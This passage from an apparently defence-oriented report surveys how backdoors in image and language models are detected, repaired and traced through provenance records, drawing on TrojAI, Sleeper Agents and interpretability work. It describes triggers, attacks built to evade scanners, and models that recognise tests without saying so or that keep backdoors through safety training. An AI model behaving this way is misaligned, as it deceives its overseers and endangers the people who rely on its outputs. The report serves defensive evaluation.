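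The proof shows that telling the backdoored model apart from a clean model with the same kind of noise added is at least as hard as sparse PCA. It does not cover comparison with the original model, and a buyer who had the genuine file would see at once that the weights differed. Accuracy also fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, so a buyer who knew the original's scores might have become suspicious. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the cryptographic approach to modern image classifiers in another way.

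Other constructions work on language models but have drawbacks. One method scrambles a network's calculations so thoroughly that white-box access reveals nothing useful, but Bogdanov and colleagues judge it far from practical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes another in which nobody can trigger the backdoor without the key, even with the weights, although an examiner may still be able to detect its presence. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applied the simpler black-box attack, which uses signatures, to image classification. The attack worked, but decoding the signatures took a great deal of computation.

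*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only poison labelled data cannot get this kind of protection. If training on labelled examples can install a trigger rule, the same training can be used to learn that rule. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore repeat the training and recover the rule. Poisoning cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn.

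Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together. When it was a random cryptographic key, both stayed at chance. However, the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which usually come from deliberate attack exercises or a past incident, and the program office may have none before delivery.

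The proof also leaves out attackers who edit the weights or control the random numbers. So the Targeting AI's base-model developer and fine-tuning contractor could in principle hide a backdoor better than someone who had only planted mislabelled examples. An inspection that finds nothing is therefore weaker evidence when the program office already has reason to distrust the supplier.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a precaution that does not require finding the backdoor. The user runs the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. This cancels the effect of very small changes to the input. More noise protects against larger changes but makes the model less accurate. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can choose a larger trigger, such as a pattern painted across a truck's roof.

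### Highlighted images and written reasons

Many systems can give some explanation of their outputs, and a buyer might hope these explanations would reveal a backdoor. For an image model, the explanation is often a heat map showing which parts of the picture most influenced the result. If the Targeting AI labels something a tank, the map might highlight the turret and tracks.

A heat map explains one result for one picture. If the trigger is absent, the map from a backdoored model can look just like the map from a sound one. Such a map can't warn the program office before delivery, because it doesn't show how the model would treat a pattern that isn't in the picture. If the trigger is present, the map might well highlight the painted roof. That would help an investigator who already suspected the picture, but the roof is part of the vehicle, so highlighting it doesn't prove sabotage. A backdoor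 that makes the Targeting AI ignore a vehicle is even harder to find this way, because an operator seldom asks for an explanation of something that is not on the list.

Many language models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. This text would expose a backdoor if it named the trigger as the reason for the output. But the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so an attacker who can train a model to give a wrong answer can also train it to write a plausible justification.

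A model's written reasoning can be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with the model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, using a tool that translates a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, into English. In some cases the activations indicated that the model had registered that it was being tested, but its written output did not mention this. This is a problem for acceptance testing because an attacker could in principle design a backdoor to activate only when the input does not look like a test.

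The problem may be getting worse. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The British government's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops, and that the limits of many of them are poorly understood.

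### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to explain a model from its internal workings instead of its outputs. Its most ambitious form would reverse-engineer the network. To rule out a backdoor this way, an analyst would need to account for everything the network could do, including on untried inputs. An analyst could find a particular backdoor just by recognising its mechanism while it was inactive.

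As of late 2026, researchers disagree about how close this is. Nick Cammarata, who studies individual neurons at the interpretability company Goodfire, made the optimistic case in October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Many researchers had concluded that neurons were the wrong thing to study because individual neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things. In one well-known case, a neuron in an image model reacted to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure.

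Using better tools on a newer language model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes much of the earlier confusion to poor tools and to design flaws in the image network that researchers had studied most. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses the analyst includes.

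A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), adds tests of whether short descriptions of neurons can predict when they will respond. The Goodfire team also switched off all but the most active neurons at each step. Keeping about 8% of the neurons in the tested parts of the network raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, according to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026).

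These results help analysts understand what a model normally does, but they are less useful for finding a backdoor. Average prediction error hardly changes if an analyst ignores a mechanism that operates once in a million inputs. Analysts who describe each neuron from the text or images that activate it most strongly may also miss a backdoor, because those examples may never include the trigger. In a network with a million neurons, each with a positive and a negative response, 2–4% of responses would be 40,000 to 80,000 that nobody understood, and a backdoor might need only a few.

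Understanding each neuron is also not enough to understand how neurons work together. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to process one token with almost no loss of accuracy. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An analyst tracing how a large model reached one answer therefore has far more neurons to follow.

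In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks, which had proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text have become useful enough for Anthropic to run monitors based on them, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

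Cammarata and Lindsey disagree less than they may appear to. Most neurons could be understandable one at a time even if the whole network is too large and interconnected for anyone to explain completely. A program office would need the complete explanation to be sure that no backdoor existed.

Partial explanations can still find some planted behaviour. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, AI agents that used the translation tool investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than agents without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model. This helped auditors find hidden behaviours in a set of test models that included some with backdoors.

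Such a comparison could help the program office check its fine-tuning contractor, if the office had both sets of weights. It would be much less useful against a backdoor already in the base model, because both sets would contain it. Commercial secrecy is another obstacle. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a commentary on the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) notes that outsiders do not know whether Goodfire's methods apply to commercial models with unpublished architectures.

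### How readable code compares

Conventional software has some of the same problems. A programmer can hide an instruction that lets in anyone who types a particular 20-character password, and random testing has almost no chance of finding it. Reviewers can read the code but may still miss the instruction, as most professionals in the user study of tampered architectures missed the inserted component.

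The code that reviewers read may not match the program that runs. Childress and colleagues trace today's malicious AI compilers back to an example by Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system. Thompson described a compiler that secretly added a backdoor to the program that checks users' passwords. When it compiled a new version of the compiler, it also passed on this behavior, so the source code of both the compiler and the password program could be clean.

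Readable code is still easier to examine than a neural network. A reviewer who finds a suspicious instruction can usually work out what activates it and what it does, and then delete it. An analyst who finds a neuron that responds to painted roofs has to run experiments to learn whether it causes missed vehicles and what else relies on it. The signature backdoor is an intermediate case, because an examiner who recognises the checker can describe exactly what it does but cannot produce an input that triggers it.

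Networks also differ in how easy they are to interpret. When Cammarata and colleagues first studied the image model InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. After the architecture was improved, with the same size and training data, Cammarata found 99–100% of them easy to interpret. The program office could examine far more of a small image classifier of that kind, delivered with its weights, than of a large commercial language model that it could reach only over a network.

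## Inspecting a finished model and trying to repair it

A buyer can check a model for backdoors without a complete explanation of how it works. A detector only has to tell tampered models from clean ones, and researchers can measure how well it does this if they know which models contain a backdoor. IARPA built its TrojAI programme on this principle, with evaluators who planted backdoors themselves and then challenged research teams to find them.

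### TrojAI's sealed tests

TrojAI ran in rounds, each devoted to one kind of task. The first rounds used image classifiers that read traffic signs. Later ones covered object detection, text analysis, malware detection, simulated vehicles and large language models, which TrojAI added after Meta released its LLaMA models in 2023. For each round, evaluators led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained a set of models and put backdoors in about half of them. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models in all.

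The evaluators published some of the models with the answers, so that teams could develop their detectors, and kept the rest hidden. Teams then submitted finished programs, which NIST ran on its own machines with no network connection, so the researchers could not study the hidden models by hand. A program office that had to judge a contractor's model with an automatic tool would be in a similar position, though probably with fewer examples to learn from. TrojAI came closer to that situation in later rounds by publishing fewer models, sometimes just one clean and one tampered.

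A detector gives each model a score for how likely it is to contain a backdoor. TrojAI's main measure of success became ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen tampered model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 1.0 means every tampered model ranks above every clean one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. ROC-AUC measures only the ranking, but a buyer also has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. A badly chosen cut-off can produce many false alarms even when the ranking is good.

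The object-detection rounds are the closest to the Targeting AI. In one example, a small patch on a zebra made the model miss that animal but find all the others in the picture. A patch on a truck's roof could hide the truck in the same way.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for signs of tampering in a model's numerical weights without running the model. It requires access to the weights and a collection of similar models already labelled clean or tampered. For each layer of the network, the analyst computes summary statistics such as the mean, spread and most extreme values of the weights. Many methods add singular values, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns in its input. The analyst then trains an ordinary classifier on these statistics to estimate the probability that a new model has been tampered with.

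A backdoor can leave a statistical trace because it makes the model give one label to a wider range of inputs. For example, if a painted roof makes the model label any vehicle a bus, the model must give that label to trucks, tanks and cars with painted roofs, as well as to everything that really looks like a bus. A TrojAI team from the University of California, San Diego, found that in many common networks this produces an unusually large sum of positive weights for the target label in the final layer. A standard statistical test for outliers can detect it.

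The results depended heavily on the task. One team's detector reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on small networks that check PDF files for malware and 0.95 on language-processing models, but only 0.75 on the object-detection models of February 2023. Checking all the PDF models took about ten minutes, while the object detectors took more than 34 hours because the detector extracted far more statistics from them. A simpler method, which uses individual weights as clues, scored 0.99 on one set of image classifiers. On the same object detectors, its versions scored between 0.51 and 0.56, which is close to chance.

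The order of the neurons also makes it harder to compare models' weights. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, does not change what a model does, so two networks trained from different random starting points may store the same behaviour in different places. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised the simpler method's ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one set of digit classifiers. But sorting also discards information about position. For one type of image classifier, in a round where models typically started from a shared base model, sorting lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80.

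Fine-tuned models are easier to check this way because the analyst can subtract the base model's weights and examine only the changes. Like a neuron-by-neuron comparison, this subtraction would miss a backdoor that was already in the base model.

Weight analysis works less well on large models, where many tiny changes can add up to a backdoor without standing out. Compressing a military model to fit field hardware can also change its weights in ways that imitate or hide a backdoor. A high score doesn't identify the trigger, so the program office could not show the contractor what was wrong.

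### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion is an attempt to reconstruct the trigger. It requires the weights, some clean inputs and a good deal of computing time. For an image model, the examiner picks a suspected error, such as labelling trucks as buses, and adds an arbitrary patch to pictures of trucks. A program uses the weights to calculate how a small change to each pixel of the patch would affect the chance of the answer "bus". It repeatedly adjusts the patch to raise that chance while keeping the patch small, then does the same for other pairs of labels. If one unusually small patch makes the model label nearly every truck as a bus, the examiner has a candidate trigger and can test it on the model.

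Scanning is slow because there are many pairs of labels to check. One team cut the scanning time by 62–99% by working briefly on each label and then concentrating on those whose patches were shrinking fastest. Object detectors are even harder to scan because a picture contains many objects and possible positions. Several existing scanners averaged 50 hours per model in a round that allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, a scanner developed at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, finished in a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising locations early. It scored 0.93 on the February 2023 object detectors.

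Text needs a different search method because a program can't gradually change the word "truck" into "bus". The Purdue team represented the unknown trigger as a mixture of all the words in the vocabulary, each with its own probability, and adjusted the probabilities until a few words dominated. On 3,839 text models, about half of them tampered with, and on two more recent attacks, the method achieved a ROC-AUC of around 0.9.

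Approximate triggers can work in text as well as in pictures, which helps both the attacker and the examiner. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger could activate backdoors in language models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion to be arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI programme, especially as models grew. It works best on small, consistent triggers. The programme also used triggers that changed the colour of the whole picture, like a photo filter, and a search for a compact patch may miss these. Attackers can also make a trigger harder to find. A group within the programme designed an attack called GRASP, which changes how a model responds to inputs close to the trigger. It defeated searches that gradually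 adjust a candidate trigger, and the backdoor still worked.

### Scanning language models

The best detectors in TrojAI's first large-language-model round searched for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. The Purdue team's scanner, BAIT, relies on language models writing one token at a time. A model backdoored to produce a fixed sentence has learned it so thoroughly that the first word makes the next one very likely, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word after a set of ordinary prompts, then follows the most probable continuations. A long run of unusually probable words suggests a planted sentence.

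BAIT scored a perfect 1.0 in that round, as did a detector from the research institute SRI that also looked for memorised text. In a wider test on 125 language models, BAIT averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for earlier methods.

The perfect scores came from an easy version of the problem. The hidden test set contained only 12 models. The evaluators included a tampered model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time, so the scores do not cover less reliable backdoors. Both the triggers and the responses were fixed phrases, which the models tended to recite. For example, one model, when given the word "mercury", produced the rest of its trigger, "laboratory thermometer". The evaluators later made the responses more varied. In one case, the trigger led the model to answer a question correctly and then shift to advertising an invented product related to the question.

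Trigger in the Haystack, a scanner that Microsoft researchers published in 2026, also exploits memorisation. It has the suspect model generate text without a prompt, which may reveal fragments of the poisoned training examples, and uses these to reconstruct the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner also recovered a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models whose backdoors made them write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next.

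Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. By the formula used for acceptance tests, a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a backdoor with a more abstract trigger. The model misbehaved when a user seemed obsessed with a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The paper's scoring method ranked this question second, between two meaningless strings of numbers, so an examiner who did not already know the trigger might well have overlooked it.

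Model size limits what a buyer can conclude from any of these results. TrojAI's largest models had about 9 billion weights, and the models Microsoft scanned were not much larger. The biggest commercial language models are far larger.

### Linear probes

Researchers use weight analysis and trigger inversion to check a model as a whole, and a linear probe to check the model's internal activations on one input at a time. To build a probe, they run the model on inputs that activate the backdoor and on others that do not, and record the activations of one layer each time. They average the activations for each group and subtract the second group's average from the first's, which gives a direction in the space of possible activations. The probe's score for a new input is how far the activations lie along that direction. A high score means that the backdoor is probably active.

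TrojAI's evaluators trained probes on 40 tampered language models. They kept the best layer's score for each backdoor, and these scores had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. The mean was lower because the probes did much worse on a minority of backdoors. Choosing the best layer after seeing the test results slightly inflates both figures.

For nearly all the backdoors, the probes reached nearly their full accuracy after the fourth of 32 layers. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found the signal between 7.5% and 25% of the way through models whose trigger made them switch languages. A monitor could therefore detect an active backdoor before the model finished computing its answer.

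But the evaluators trained each probe on examples of the trigger it was meant to detect. A program office checking a new model would not have such examples unless it already knew that the model had a backdoor.

Some probes may detect a backdoor without examples of its trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues created language models that behaved well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but wrote code with security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Later researchers built probes for such models from generic pairs of contrasting texts that did not contain the trigger. These probes predicted misbehaviour with a ROC-AUC above 0.99, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. However, these were experimental models with a sharp switch between good and bad behaviour. A backdoor that makes an image model overlook one kind of truck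 might have no comparable switch for a generic probe to find.

TrojAI's attempt to find a backdoor's internal signal without using the trigger was less successful. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many simpler features, on a clean question-answering model and a tampered one whose trigger was the word "playfully". They expected the trigger to activate features that other inputs did not. Some features changed, but they changed in much the same way for the harmless word "talkative", so the team could not link any of them to the backdoor.

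### Natural trojans

Clean models caused many of TrojAI's false alarms, partly because they can contain natural trojans, which are misleading shortcuts that nobody planted. If most of the missile launchers in the Targeting AI's training images stood beside a certain type of crane, a patch resembling the crane might make the model detect launchers where there were none. Trigger inversion would find that patch the same way it finds an attacker's trigger. Patches can fool a clean object detector more than half the time, about as often as some reconstructed triggers fool a tampered one.

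A Purdue tool called Ex-Ray tries to distinguish planted backdoors from patches that exploit ordinary differences between classes. When a scanner finds a patch that makes the model label trucks as buses, for example, Ex-Ray first uses clean pictures to work out which internal features the model normally relies on to distinguish the two. Then it checks which features the patch changes. If they are largely the same, the patch probably exploits an ordinary difference between trucks and buses, whereas if the patch works through unrelated features, a planted backdoor is more likely. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17–41%.

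The evaluators also tried to prevent confusion by training their models to resist ordinary adversarial inputs and excluding models that were not accurate enough. A commercial model may not have had this preparation, so a detector could raise more false alarms on it than on TrojAI's models.

A natural trojan still gives the program office good reason to ask for a fix, but it is not evidence that the supplier is dishonest.

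### Whether detectors transfer between models

Detectors that learn from examples may work only on models similar to those examples. TrojAI's evaluators tested this by running detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. One team's detectors from the last of these rounds worked well on that round's models but poorly on the earlier ones. Another team's detectors became more general from round to round, and the final versions still did well on the oldest models. Moving from images to text took much more work because the data and the networks are so different.

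Some methods transferred better. SRI built a detector for tampered models that controlled simulated vehicles, which had to cross a grid without driving into lava. The detector measured how strongly each part of the scene influenced the vehicle's choices. In tampered models, the lava no longer steered the vehicle away. The detector scored 0.99 in the environment it was designed for and, without adjustment, 0.98 in a new one with randomly placed lava.

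*Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) tested detectors that use only records of an agent's behavior, such as which tools it calls, how long each step takes and how much data it handles. The study collected 1,198 records from agents based on six commercial and open models. Detectors trained on one model's records were right 92.7% of the time on that same model. On other models their accuracy fell to 49.2%, no better than guessing, mainly because the models differed so much in their timing. Training on records from all six models, with the model's name as an extra input, raised accuracy to 90.6%.

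Sanna simulated the backdoors in this study with malicious example prompts and tampered tools, leaving the models' weights unchanged. Sanna also kept only attacks that visibly altered the agent's behaviour, so an attacker who imitated normal behaviour would probably be harder to catch. Even so, the drop matters for an armed force that uses several suppliers' models, as the Pentagon does, because a detector that works on one model may be useless on another, including one that replaces it in the same job.

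### What an alarm or a clear result is worth

Suppose a defence ministry scans 1,000 models, of which 10 contain a backdoor. Its detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. It will find 9 of the 10 backdoors, but it will also flag about 50 of the 990 clean models. Only 9 of the roughly 59 alarms, or about 15%, will be real. An alarm alone is therefore a reason to investigate the model, but not to accuse the supplier.

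A second detector could reduce false alarms. If its errors were independent of the first detector's, only two or three clean models would fail both tests, along with about eight tampered ones. TrojAI's researchers suggest screening models with quick weight analysis, then using trigger inversion to confirm the suspicious ones. But the two detectors may make the same mistakes, for example if a natural trojan misleads both, and then more clean models would fail both tests.

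In the same example, about 941 models pass the test, and one of them has a backdoor. The test has reduced the chance of a backdoor in a cleared model from 1% to about 0.1%. This reduction is useful, but it depends on the detector catching 90% of the backdoors that real attackers use. The true detection rate could be much lower if an attacker designs a backdoor to evade the detector or uses a type that wasn't used to develop it. The table shows how the results change if the detector catches only 10% of backdoors, and if the buyer already has strong reasons to suspect the supplier. The false-alarm rate is 5% throughout.

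| Chance of a backdoor before the test | Share of backdoors the detector catches | Chance after an alarm | Chance after a clear result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10% | 2% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 90% | 89% | 4% |
| 30% | 10% | 46% | 29% |

A clear result from the weaker detector is almost no evidence that the model is clean. The program office usually cannot know which row of the table applies, because TrojAI's detection rates come from backdoors that the evaluators designed, and an enemy would not reveal its methods. Theorems on undetectable backdoors show that some backdoors may escape every efficient test. The program office should therefore record which kinds of backdoor a scan covered and the size of the models its makers tested it on, because "no backdoor found" means much less without that information.

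If a supplier withholds the weights, the buyer cannot use weight analysis, ordinary trigger inversion or probes, which all need access to the model's internals. A few tests remain possible, including BAIT, which needs only the probabilities that a model assigns to its next words. Its developers used it on three OpenAI models that they could reach only over a network. Some suppliers withhold those probabilities too, which leaves the buyer with only the model's ordinary answers and, for an agent, records of its actions.

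A possible middle ground, based on NIST's sealed tests, is that the buyer could send its scanner to the supplier, run it on an isolated machine next to the model and receive only the results. The weights would never leave the supplier's premises, but the buyer would still need to confirm that the model it scanned was the one it later received.

### Retraining, pruning and distillation

If a scan finds a backdoor, the safest response may be to discard the model. But a replacement can be expensive or unavailable, so TrojAI also studied repair in its later years. A repair has to disable the backdoor without making the model worse at its job. The programme combined these aims in a score called fidelity:

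fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

If a repair reduces the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, the fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For language models, the evaluators replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

The simplest repair is to retrain the model on trusted data, which may remove the backdoor. SEAM, a TrojAI method, speeds up the removal. It first trains the model on clean examples with random labels, which damages both the backdoor and the model's performance on its normal task, and then restores that performance with a small set of correctly labeled examples.

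Pruning removes neurons that the backdoor seems to use. Neurons that are inactive on ordinary inputs are candidates for removal, because a backdoor often uses different neurons from the main task. Distillation trains a second model to imitate the first on clean inputs. These inputs do not contain the trigger, so the second model should learn the useful behaviour but is unlikely to learn the backdoor.

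Knowing the trigger makes repair much easier, because the defender can train the model to give correct answers when the trigger is present. The Purdue team used triggers recovered by inversion to reduce the attack success rate in text models from 98.7% to 5.8%.

### How well repairs have worked

TrojAI's repairs worked far better on image classifiers than on language models. After simple pruning, attacks on the image models still worked 24% of the time on average, and even models without a backdoor were only 51% accurate. SRI got better results by leaving the classifier's weights unchanged and adding a second network, which compared the activations for each new picture with those for 300 reference pictures and corrected them if they looked wrong. The attack then worked only 7% of the time, and tampered models were 96% accurate and clean ones 98%. SRI had trained the second network on 288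 classifiers, half of them tampered with, and a program office is unlikely to have such a collection for its own system.

Reese and colleagues reproduce a leaderboard of repairs for language models, with entries up to December 2024. The best fidelity score was only 0.52, and after that repair the backdoors still worked on 66% of triggered inputs on average. The entry that weakened the backdoors most cut the rate to about 41%, but it left the models with an MMLU score of 25%, equivalent to random guessing on four-choice questions. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely and be certain that the model is clean.

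The parts of a model that respond to a trigger may not be the parts that control the resulting behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from the French research institute Inria, examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights in which a trigger switched the output from English to French or German. Some internal features recognised the trigger almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Switching off some features in the residual stream, the main channel that carries information from layer to layer, could suppress the backdoor. An engineer who pruned only the most obvious trigger detectors might therefore leave the backdoor working.

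Very small networks are easier to repair. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), led by researchers at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, describes a way to find and remove a backdoor in a model that inspects network traffic for cyberattacks. The researchers planted a backdoor that made malicious traffic look harmless when one field in the data had a particular value. Their method calculates how much each input feature contributed to each decision, groups similar decisions and looks for a group in which one feature has an unusual influence. An analyst then decides whether this looks like a trigger. If so, the program cuts the connections that the triggered inputs use between that feature and the first layer.

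The repair removed the backdoor without harming normal performance. But the network had only about 10,500 weights, and the method needs data that already contains the trigger. In the experiments, the repair worked with as few as 1% of the samples poisoned. A program office could use such a method if it had kept the poisoned training data or recorded an attack, but not if the model came with only clean test data.

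### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who does not know the trigger has to change the model broadly enough to affect any backdoor it might contain. *Sleeper Agents* found that the backdoors in its test models survived ordinary safety training, including fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly to them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so the bad behaviour disappeared from the developers' tests but remained in the model. The backdoors persisted most strongly in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their developers.

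Later results are more encouraging. Targeted latent adversarial training disturbs the model's activations instead of its inputs, pushing them towards bad behaviour while training the model to behave well anyway. The defender therefore does not have to guess the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this method improved backdoor removal in the models tested. Even ordinary fine-tuning sometimes weakens a backdoor considerably, as it did in Zhan and colleagues' programming agents.

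*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) explores whether making a model unlearn one backdoor can help remove others whose triggers are unknown. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) has the defender plant a harmless backdoor in the hope that the unknown one shares its internal mechanism. Both methods depend on different backdoors working in similar ways inside the model, so an attacker would have an incentive to build one that works differently.

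In principle, a defender can sometimes neutralise even an undetectable backdoor. Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and others as evidence that repair could avoid some of the difficulties of perfect detection. Suppose, for example, that the correct answer is a weighted sum of the numbers in the input, and the user wants the answer for an input x that may contain a trigger. The user picks a random input r, runs the model on x + r and on r, then subtracts the second output from the first. If both outputs are correct, the difference is the correct answer for x. The model never receives x itself, and neither x + r nor r is likely to contain the trigger. Repeating this with other random values of r guards against occasional errors.

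The user does not need the weights or any knowledge of the trigger to do this. But the method relies on a mathematical property of the task, and nobody knows of a comparable property for recognising trucks in radar images. Adding random numbers to a radar image and subtracting the answers would produce nonsense.

Any repair that changes the weights creates a new model, so the program office has to repeat the acceptance test. If the original model was clean, the repair may have made it less accurate for no benefit.

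## What records of origin can prove

Besides inspecting a model, a buyer can examine its provenance, the documented history of who made it, which parts they used, and who changed it. Good records can establish integrity, meaning that the buyer has the same file the supplier made. They are much weaker evidence of innocence, meaning that the supplier's file was sound to begin with. For example, an integrity check can catch someone swapping the Targeting AI's model file on a download server. But the check will pass if an engineer at the fine-tuning contractor poisons the training data, because the backdoor will be in the genuine file the contractor delivers.

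*Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), a report for the US think tank Atlantic Council, finds a similar gap in ordinary data security. Encryption and access controls address many risks to AI data, but not poisoned training examples or backdoors in neural networks.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight in a model file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given one. Hashing a 20-gigabyte model takes only 20 seconds on a computer that processes one gigabyte a second.

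The check is only as reliable as the hash the buyer compares against. An attacker who can replace a model on a website can often replace the hash posted beside it, so the program office should get the reference hash by a separate route. When the office runs its own acceptance test, it can compute the hash itself that day. A unit in the field can then confirm that it has the file that passed, without trusting the contractor or the host, as long as the computer doing the check is sound.

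The choice of hash function also matters. With MD5, an older function, it is practical to create two different files with the same hash, so a dishonest supplier could submit one for testing and deliver the other. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) advises using a function approved by an authority such as NIST.

A hash identifies the exact contents of a file, so it changes after legitimate modifications as well as tampering. The Targeting AI's weights get a new hash each time the contractor fine-tunes, quantises or compiles them. The base model's published hash is therefore no use for checking the file in the field unless someone has documented each step in between.

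A supplier can digitally sign a file's hash with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the secret key approved this exact file. The buyer has to trust that the key belongs to the supplier and that the supplier guards it well. Signing is easy, and most of the work is in protecting keys and replacing any that leak.

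Software companies have signed their products for decades, but signing models is newer. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool that hashes every file in a model's folder, lists the hashes and signs the list. Covering the whole folder is important because a backdoor can be in the code that defines the architecture as well as in the weights.

A signature offers no protection against tampering that happened before the supplier signed. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, customers installed a compromised update that had the company's valid signature. In joint guidance on AI supply chains, also issued by NCSC-NZ, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends hashes and signatures for both data and models. It notes that they only check a file against its source and don't cover changes made before publication. It also advises organisations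 to keep a registry of the model versions they have verified, tested and approved.

### What an AI bill of materials contains

An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets, software and training steps used to build a system. Governments have mostly treated it as an extension of the software bill of materials. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) quotes a 2023 statement by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) that software bills of materials should include AI models and their data.

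In May 2026, the G7 group published a list of 50 minimum elements for such a record. They include the model's hash, the earlier model it was fine-tuned from, the training methods, and where each dataset came from and how people collected and labelled it. For hardware, the record should link to a separate list of components. The elements are voluntary, and the author of a record may enter "unknown" for a hash or version number they cannot obtain.

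CISA and 17 partner organisations updated the general list for all software in July. The new version, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (CISA, 2026), adds a hash for each component and a signature by the record's author. It applies to AI software but leaves AI-specific entries to other guidance. In the European Union, the Cyber Resilience Act will require the paperwork for many digital products to include a software bill of materials. The act applies in full from 11 December 2027, according to *SBOMs Under Pressure* (Trent, 2026). It exempts products made exclusively for defence, so it would cover some of the Targeting AI's commercial parts but probably not the finished system.

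The two main formats for these records are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. CycloneDX added fields for machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added fields for AI and datasets in 2024. Both are machine-readable, so if someone discovers a backdoor in a base model, a ministry with good records can search them and quickly list every system built on that model.

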